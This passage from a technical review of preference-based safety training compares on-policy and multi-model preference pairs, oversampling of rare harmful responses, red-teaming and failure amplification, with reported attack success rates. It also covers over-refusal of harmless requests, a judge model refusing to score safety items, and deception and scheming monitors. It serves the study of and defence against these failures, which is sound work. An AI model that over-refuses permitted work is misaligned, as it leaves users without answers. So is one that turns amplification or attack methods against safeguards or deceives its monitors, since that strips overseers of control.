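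π_θ(y) exp(−k r(y)),

where k sets the strength. This tilts the policy in the opposite direction from π*. In the original toy example, k = 10 would make C 59% of the samples, whereas the tilt towards π* at β = 0.5 reduces it to 0.014%.

Sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so RePULSe trains a second language model to approximate it. The training objective encourages the second model to cover many kinds of bad response instead of concentrating on one. Sampling from the original policy instead would rarely produce bad responses.

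Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a single prompt and at most two output tokens. With outputs this short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. They gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe achieved this with half as many policy updates.

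This form of deliberate oversampling relies on a reward model that scores harmful responses lower than refusals. If the reward model scored C as highly as a refusal, the tilt would make C no more common relative to refusals than it is under the policy.

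## Pairs built from the outputs of several models

Preference pairs can also contain responses from models other than the one being trained. A *multi-model pool* is a set of responses to the same prompt from several models, and developers form pairs by choosing among them. In direct pairing, a simpler method, the preferred response always comes from another source, often a stronger model, and the rejected response always comes from the model being trained.

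In direct pairing, the model that wrote a response determines its label. A network that recognises which model wrote each response can therefore fit every label without learning anything about harm. Recognising the model is easy. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a classifier that identified which of four models of similar size had written a response 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when one model wrote all the responses with different sampling methods, a classifier telling two methods apart was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

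Suppose a stronger model writes refusals in a style that the toy policy almost never uses, and each pair prefers one of these refusals to a random response from the policy. Nine pairs in ten then compare two refusals. Suppose also that the network has one feature for the stronger model's style and, as before, one for the amount of dangerous help. Every pair differs in style but few differ in the amount of help, so the first gradient on the style feature is about 20 times as large. Once style alone raises the preferred response's implicit reward to 4 above the other's, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to below 0.02 and training almost stops. If β = 0.5 and the policy still mostly answers in its own style, C has by then fallen only from 0.001 to about 0.0007, compared with 0.00014 at the optimum.

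### Attack rates for seven kinds of pair

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of preference pairs for safety training on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built pairs in seven ways for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and ran DPO for three passes with β = 0.1.

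For the "own outputs" pairs, the trained model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. For the pools, the reward model picked them from responses by all six models, or by those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models. In direct pairing, the rejected response was always the trained model's own. The preferred response came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the dataset, where human labellers had preferred it to another model's response. The dataset's original human-labelled pairs were a baseline.

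Wang and colleagues tested each trained model on the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Model | Own outputs | Pool of 11 | Pool of 6 | Human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o over own | Larger model over own | Dataset's preferred over own |
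|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 25 | 39 | 22 | 53 | 47 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 30 | 26 | 27 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 30 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 25 | 52 | 62 | 56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 66 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Average | 14.3 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 56.5 |

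Pairs built from a model's own outputs gave the lowest rate for all six models, and Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF. Direct pairing gave a much higher rate than either pool. The advantage of own outputs over the larger pool is less certain, because with 100 prompts only the two Llama models show a gap that chance would not easily produce.

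Wang and colleagues also counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and this measure reverses that part of the ordering. The larger pool had the lowest or joint lowest rate for every model, averaging 36% compared with 54% for own outputs. However, keyword counts are crude. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on human-labelled pairs, the keyword rate was 90% and GPT-4o's was 4%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a similar problem. An automatic check did not recognise six of 218 responses as refusals, but a manual reading found only one real safety failure among them. GPT-4o's ranking is therefore more credible, but the keyword result is a reason to be cautious about the smaller gaps.

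The source of the pairs made little difference on general tasks. Each model's average score on five benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU, varied by at most two percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is specific to safety. But they trained the models for this comparison on different prompts, from UltraFeedback, so the scores do not show how capable the unsafe models were. Scores on individual benchmarks also varied more than the averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses to its own, compared with 47% when trained on the original dataset. Its TruthfulQA score was higher with GPT-4o's responses, at 50% compared with 39%.

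### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the high attack rates to differences in style that predict the preference labels too well. When they trained the model to prefer GPT-4o's responses to its own, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the model had written both responses, the loss fell slowly and stayed much higher. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the preferred and rejected responses overlapped when the model had written both.

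Across all the models and datasets, attack rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. If preferred and rejected responses are almost indistinguishable, the labels may carry little information about safety, or may contradict each other. The datasets also differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that separability caused the lower attack rates.

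Attempts to remove particular cues did not help. Wang and colleagues started with pairs in which the preferred response came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model itself, which gave an attack rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 prompts, chance could explain all three changes.

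These failures do not rule out style, because the model that wrote a response can be identified without such cues. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the accuracy of this identification was still 93.0% when prompts asked for one short paragraph and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. It stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased or translated the responses.

However, training can still improve a model when the preference labels depend only on which model wrote each response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built pairs in which the preferred response always came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 general benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for a dataset built with much stronger models and GPT-4o's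 labels. Neither Qwen model was the one being trained, so the pairs did not teach the trained model to avoid its own way of writing.

A model can fit its training pairs well without becoming safer, even when it wrote both responses in each pair. The Manacá model fitted pairs of its own responses, yet it refused none of four prompts taken from those pairs. The developers attribute this to the training metric, which compares two given responses, whereas behaviour depends on what the model writes from the first token onwards. With β = 0.1, the final margin of 1.03 means that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one had risen about 30,000-fold. A particular refusal can gain that much over the rejected response and still be far too improbable to appear.

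### Wrong labels and other explanations

Direct pairing also marks the model's own response as rejected when that response is a good refusal. In the toy example this happens in 90% of pairs. Training then lowers the probability of the model's usual refusal, and likelihood displacement can shift some of that probability to harmful responses. This could produce high attack rates even if the network ignored style.

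The human-labelled pairs show that preferred responses from another model are not harmful in themselves. These pairs contain the same preferred responses as one of the direct pairings and differ only in taking the rejected response from the dataset instead of from the trained model, but their average attack rate is 25.7% instead of 56.5%. This fits both explanations, because authorship no longer predicts the label, but the labels are also better, since people compared the two responses in each pair.

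Relabelling the direct pairs with a reward model could separate the two explanations, because it would correct many wrong labels without changing which models wrote the responses. Wang and colleagues describe such variants but report no attack rates for them. They also report no attack rates from before DPO, so it is unclear whether direct pairing made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

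The way the reward model picked responses may also have helped the "own outputs" pairs. A harmful response is more likely to appear when the worst of several is chosen than when only one is drawn. If a model gives C once in 1,000 attempts, six draws per prompt would include C for about 60 of 10,000 prompts, compared with about 10 for direct pairing with one draw.

### What a test with 100 prompts can detect

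A model that gives no harmful responses to 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The best result in the table, one failure in 100, is compatible with a rate as high as about 5%. If a model gave C once in 1,000 attempts on every prompt, it would complete the test without a failure about 90% of the time.

The test is therefore large enough to distinguish 14% from 55%, but too small to show what happens to a rare harmful response. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 responses without a failure. If a method raised the probability of C from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the attack rate would probably not change.

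The judge can reduce the sample further by refusing to score some items. The Manacá developers found that Claude, their judge on another benchmark, refused to score two of the benchmark's six safety items, whatever the model had answered. In earlier reports, they had averaged the remaining scores without saying that two items were missing.

### Harmful responses that the model seldom writes

The main argument for pools is that another model may often give a response that the trained model almost never gives. Suppose five of six models give C once in 1,000 attempts and the sixth gives it once in ten. With one response from each model, C would be available for about 1,045 of 10,000 prompts, compared with about 60 if one of the first five models wrote all six responses. A reward model that recognised C as the worst response would put it in the pair for every prompt where it was available.

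The experiment by Wang and colleagues hardly tests this argument, because harmful responses were common in most of their models. Even after training on its own outputs, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 29% of the test prompts, so it can supply plenty of harmful responses for its own training. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had the lowest attack rates, but the test could not distinguish training it on its own outputs from training it on either pool.

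Training against another model's harmful answer also helps only if that answer shares features with the trained model's own version of it.

### Own and foreign responses in other safety studies

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, compared training a model on its own responses with training it on another model's, using supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. They told each model that a harmful prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. Their main score averages three rates of harmful responses with the rate of refusing harmless prompts, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, training on its own responses lowered the score from 19.6% to 4.5%, while the best method using a larger model's responses reached 15.4%. Training on a model's own responses gave the best score for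 six of the seven models. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored 19.1% with its own responses and 13.6% with a larger model's.

Training Qwen3-8B on its own samples without the instruction to refuse gave a score of 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. The filter in this comparison kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe, so a prompt that the model answered safely half the time had a 3% chance of passing. The model already handled most of the prompts that passed well.

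Lee and colleagues trained two small models from different families, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, on each other's responses. In one case, this improved safety more than training on the model's own responses. The DeepSeek model's score, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's responses and by 8.0 with its own. But training on the other family's responses consistently weakened reasoning, and Qwen lost 22.6 points on the reasoning tests.

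Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, made a similar comparison using DPO on a 1.9-billion-parameter model. The preferred refusals were written either by people or by the model itself when prompted to refuse. The model gave the human-written refusals very low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Li and colleagues therefore used the model's own refusals, but they published no attack rates for the two versions.

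These studies favour a model's own responses mainly because they disturb the model less. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) likewise reports that responses from other sources give strong supervision but may pull the model away from its usual way of answering.

When the content is harmful, training a model on its own responses is not always safer than training it on another model's. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice and measured how often it then misbehaved more broadly. When the training prompts explicitly asked for poor advice, the model trained on Qwen's answers misbehaved up to 29.8% of the time if a test prompt contained a trigger, while the model trained on GPT-4.1's own answers never did. When the training prompts were ordinary security questions, the model misbehaved in standard tests 56.3% of the time after training on Qwen's answers and 76.8% of the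 time after training on GPT-4.1's own.

Developers could also train a model first on responses from several models and then on its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that responses from other models help more early in preference training and a model's own responses help more later. The early pairs could include harmful responses that the model seldom writes itself. The study tested general alignment, so it does not show whether this order would reduce rare harmful responses.

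## Oversampling harmful responses on purpose

If a harmful response C is too rare to appear in enough preference pairs, developers can deliberately add pairs that contain it. Under ideal conditions, where the sampler doesn't affect the optimum, these extra pairs improve the evidence about C without changing the policy that training aims at.

Suppose developers again collect 10,000 labelled pairs for the toy prompt, but include C in 1,000 of them. If C is paired with A and B in their usual proportions, about 901 pairs compare it with A and 99 compare it with B. These pairs can replace some of the roughly 8,100 on-policy pairs that would compare the refusal with itself, since the toy policy learns nothing from comparing identical responses.

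| | Pairs from the reference policy | C in 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs containing C | 20 | 1,000 |
| Labels that favour C | 5 or 6 | About 280 |
| First push on C | −0.00044 | −0.022 |
| Typical error in the odds of C (β = 0.5) | 2.7 times | 1.15 times |

The push on C is now about as strong as the push on B. More labels favour C, but they do less damage because the majority against it is clear. The final probability of C would usually fall between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 6,000, close to the optimum of 1 in 6,900. Oversampling can't take it much lower, because the optimum depends on the rewards and β.

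Researchers need importance weights to estimate the rate of C, but using them in DPO training would undo much of the effect of oversampling. The weights would multiply the loss on each pair containing C by 0.02, so 1,000 pairs would count as 20. A tabular policy would still eventually reach the same optimum, but the first push on C would drop back to −0.00044. A network that can't fit every pair would again fit the other pairs at the expense of those containing C.

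Repeating the 20 natural pairs 50 times each is a poor substitute for collecting 1,000 separately labelled pairs. The training push would be as strong, but it would still be based on only 20 labels, so the typical error would stay at a factor of 2.7. In the toy example, a single copy of C would be enough if a thousand labellers compared it with other responses. A real model can word a harmful answer in many ways, so developers also need many different examples.

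The response that C is paired with matters when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. The earlier labellers who dislike refusals prefer A to C only 55% of the time, but B to C 95% of the time. DPO divides C's odds against A by 1.5 if C always appears opposite A, but divides the same odds by about 540 if C always appears opposite B.

### Finding enough harmful responses

Collecting 1,000 copies of C from the reference policy takes about a million responses if C occurs once in 1,000 responses, and about a billion if it occurs once in a million.

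Red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, can find prompts on which the model fails more often. A harmful response appears in 10% of on-policy pairs when the model gives one about 5% of the time. Angell and colleagues found a paraphrase with a 28% chance of a harmful answer, and 40% of on-policy pairs for that prompt would contain one harmful and one harmless response. The model produces these responses without being altered, but they provide direct evidence only about the prompts that the search found.

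The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes adversarial training as a game of "cat and mouse" with attackers, because developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), red-teaming regularly misses failures before deployment. A public competition gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. These attacks could supply many training prompts, but they also show how much the companies' earlier safety training had missed.

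Developers can also use active selection, generating many responses and paying labellers only for the pairs likely to be informative. Suppose an automatic judge screens a million responses to the toy prompt, catches every C and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 11,000 responses, of which 1,000 would be C. Pairing each flagged response with an ordinary refusal would put C in about 9% of the pairs, even though most of the judge's flags are wrong. But if C had a probability of 1 in a million, the same screen would flag about 10,000 responses, and only one would be C.

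Developers can also alter the model so that it fails more often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did this to measure how often a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code fails. The correct code takes the same time to compare two secret tokens whatever they are. The failure is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand samples from this model typically contained no failures. The researchers reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the model's token probabilities, and continued past the original model in the same direction. When they went past it by 4.5 times the size of the fine-tuning change, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. At that rate, 1,000 failures would require about 8,300 samples.

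The toy example shows why this works. Training to the optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) before normalising. Moving a distance α from the reference policy in the opposite direction therefore multiplies it by exp(−αr/β), the same tilt towards bad responses that RePULSe uses. With α = 4.5 and β = 0.5, C makes up 45% of the samples.

However, artificially produced failures may differ from natural ones. Reichherzer and colleagues found that failures in short expressions took a single form, while failures in longer functions took several forms that amplification didn't always reproduce. Training on the amplified samples would not directly discourage the missing forms. Some amplified failures may also be responses that the deployed model would almost never write, so penalising them would use up labels for little benefit.

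Developers' reports contain some evidence about how many failures ordinary testing finds. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, enough to be useful for training if the flags are correct. They also cite an anti-scheming study that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 attempts, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports no attempts to get round an automatic reviewer. Neither of these results gives developers any examples to train on.

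### Training on the failures that people find

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in searching for failures and training on them. The researchers did not use preference pairs. They trained a classifier to filter the output of a story generator. Given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, the classifier had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to a character.

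They oversampled injurious examples in two ways. They chose story prompts that were more likely to lead to an injury, so about 10% of the initial training examples were injurious, compared with 2.4% in a test set collected without that selection. They also repeated injurious examples up to five times during training. The repetition seemed to help in a preliminary test, but the effect was not statistically significant.

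They then added examples that the classifier had wrongly accepted. Contractors wrote the first 1,492 by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce another 12,514, and contractors wrote a further 4,904 with a tool that suggested words likely to fool the classifier. Not all of these examples described injuries, but a much higher share did in each of the three sets than in ordinary stories.

After the classifier had trained on all three sets, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But on ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the rate. The experiment is therefore evidence that adversarial training makes the classifier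 more resistant to similar attacks, but it doesn't show whether the training affects naturally occurring failures.

The contractors' examples also tended to be borderline, especially against the stronger classifiers. Researchers using the same tool found more blatant failures in those classifiers. Borderline examples would have a further drawback in preference training, because labellers who can barely tell which response is worse choose almost at random.

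Later proposals include new training algorithms and larger-scale adversarial training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems remain vulnerable.

### Selecting safety examples

Two recent studies used existing safety data instead of searching for new failures. Both used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses and uses no rejected responses. They address the related problem that fine-tuning a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals. Developers can mix in safety examples to prevent this.

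In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted safety data into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. Refusals of harmful requests worked best, so their main method used only these, in equal numbers from each category of harm. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus between 50 and 1,000 of these refusals.

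| Safety examples added | Attack success rate, random selection | Attack success rate, selected by behaviour and category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most when examples were scarce. But 250 random examples gave a lower attack rate than 150 selected ones, so adding 100 examples lowered the rate more than careful selection did. Selection is most useful when safety examples are expensive or when adding more would cause too many refusals.

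In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected examples according to what the model lacks. They averaged the model's internal activations over 100 safe refusals and, separately, over 100 harmful answers. A response's refusal score is how much closer its activations are to the average refusal than to the average harmful answer. For each candidate prompt, they subtracted the score of the model's own response from the score of the safe response in the dataset, and kept the prompts with the largest differences.

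They tested this on models fine-tuned for seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows average attack success rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct with safety data from two sources.

| Safety examples | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% |
| Random | 59.23% | 7.50% |
| Selected by behaviour and category | 27.89% | 6.04% |
| Selected by DataRx | 13.70% | 4.31% |

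Random examples from BeaverTails made the model much less safe than no safety data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Much of the improvement over random selection may therefore come from leaving out bad data. A cleaner comparison used 100 examples selected either by the refusal score of the safe response alone or by the gap. Selecting by the gap lowered the same model's attack rate from 6.74% to 3.22% with BeaverTails and from 3.36% to 0.67% with Aegis.

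In another test, they divided prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and used the same refusal as the training response for every prompt. For all three models they tried, training on the prompts answered unsafely led to lower attack rates than training on the refused ones. Since the responses were identical, the advantage must have come from the prompts.

This supports focusing safety data on a model's actual failures, but the method as tested would miss most rare ones. It compares the safe response with one response sampled from the model. If the model answers a prompt harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, the sampled response will usually be a refusal and the prompt will get a low score. Even 100 responses per prompt would reveal the failure only about 10% of the time.

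The selection could also produce preference pairs in which the model's unsafe answer is rejected and the dataset's refusal is preferred. Because this is a form of direct pairing, it would risk the same style shortcut unless the model also wrote the refusals.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Both studies of safety-data selection also measured unnecessary refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Pham and colleagues found that these refusals became more common as they added safety examples. Zhang and colleagues found that better safety generally came with more unnecessary refusals.

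Rejecting harmless text does more damage in some uses of a model than in others. The classifier that Ziegler and colleagues trained rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet the quality of the stories hardly changed, because the generator could produce another continuation. A chatbot that refuses a harmless question, however, leaves the user without an answer.

With preference pairs, oversampling can increase unnecessary refusals if the network can't fit every pair separately. Suppose a single internal setting controls how readily the network refuses any request. Pairs in which A is preferred to C raise this setting, while pairs from harmless requests, in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal, lower it. The reward difference is 1 in both kinds of pair. With β = 0.5, the optimal setting depends on how common each kind is.

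| Share of pairs comparing A with C | Share from harmless requests | Harmless requests refused | Odds of C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 2% | 1 to 900 |
| 0.2% | 5% | 0.3% | 1 to 145 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.7% | 1 to 1,700 |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 1 to 900 |

Without oversampling, training makes the model more helpful but also makes C over six times as likely relative to A. Oversampling C reverses both changes. Adding more harmless requests then cancels the gain in safety, because this network can only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

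A network that represents dangerous and harmless requests separately can fit both sets of pairs. To encourage this separation, developers could add pairs in which a harmless request closely resembles a dangerous one and the helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. Harmless requests on unrelated subjects would do less to teach the distinction.

### Pairs of two harmful responses

Red-teaming can work too well. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 90% of the time, 81% of on-policy pairs contain two harmful responses.

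Suppose a policy refuses 10% of the time, gives a mildly harmful answer 60% of the time and gives a severely harmful one 30% of the time. Training uses only pairs of the two harmful answers, and labellers judge the mild one better by a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, a tabular policy that fits this difference gives the severe answer 6% of the time, but the mild answer rises to 89% and refusals fall to 5%. The total share of harmful answers therefore rises from 90% to 95%.

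Razin and colleagues likewise saw refusal rates fall after training only on pairs of non-refusals. Developers can add the missing comparison by pairing each harmful answer with a refusal. Pairs of harmful answers may still be useful alongside these, since they teach the model which failures are worse.

### Labels that say little about safety

More pairs containing C help only if the labels reflect how harmful it is. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested whether preferences reflect harm in medicine. Clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and also rated each answer for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. The study did not train any models.

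In 46.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician rated the chosen answer no more harmless than the rejected one. In 19.8%, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety measure. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than harmlessness and accuracy did.

These figures are less worrying than the title suggests. Most of the 46.0% were ties, and the chosen answer was strictly less harmless in only 4.0% of comparisons, so when the ratings differed, the clinician chose the more harmless answer about 93% of the time. Completeness can also affect a patient's safety, so it isn't purely a matter of presentation. However, the same clinician chose the answer and gave the ratings, and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

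Ties on harmlessness should be less common when developers deliberately pair a refusal with a harmful answer. The greater danger is then that labellers reward a detailed answer over a short refusal. Suppose they prefer the harmful answer, C, to the refusal, A, 55% of the time. The chance that most labels favour C is 59% with 20 comparisons and about 99.9% with 1,000. Oversampling would therefore teach the model the wrong preference more reliably, and the odds of C against A would rise by about half at the optimum.

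Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that differences in taste can't produce this error if labellers share a large enough penalty for unsafe behaviour. They assume that each labeller's reward is the sum of this penalty and a personal part. For a choice between single responses, if the penalty is more than twice the size of the largest personal reward, positive or negative, every labeller ranks safe responses above unsafe ones, and a reward model trained on unlimited data learns to do the same.

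Even then, the model learns the labellers' other preferences along with safety. Lin and Brown also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the learned reward ranks everything as that group does. In their simulated control tasks, where the majority supplied ten times as many labels as the others, the learned reward still favoured safe behaviour but overvalued whatever the majority liked. If a small team labels most of the harmful pairs, its taste in refusals could influence the model in the same way.

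Developers can reduce these problems by asking about safety separately. When a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other as more harmless or more accurate, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the preference before ranking the models. The same rule could correct training labels, although it would leave ties unchanged. Developers could instead ask labellers only which response would do more harm when the pairs are built to teach refusal, and collect judgements of style and helpfulness on other pairs.
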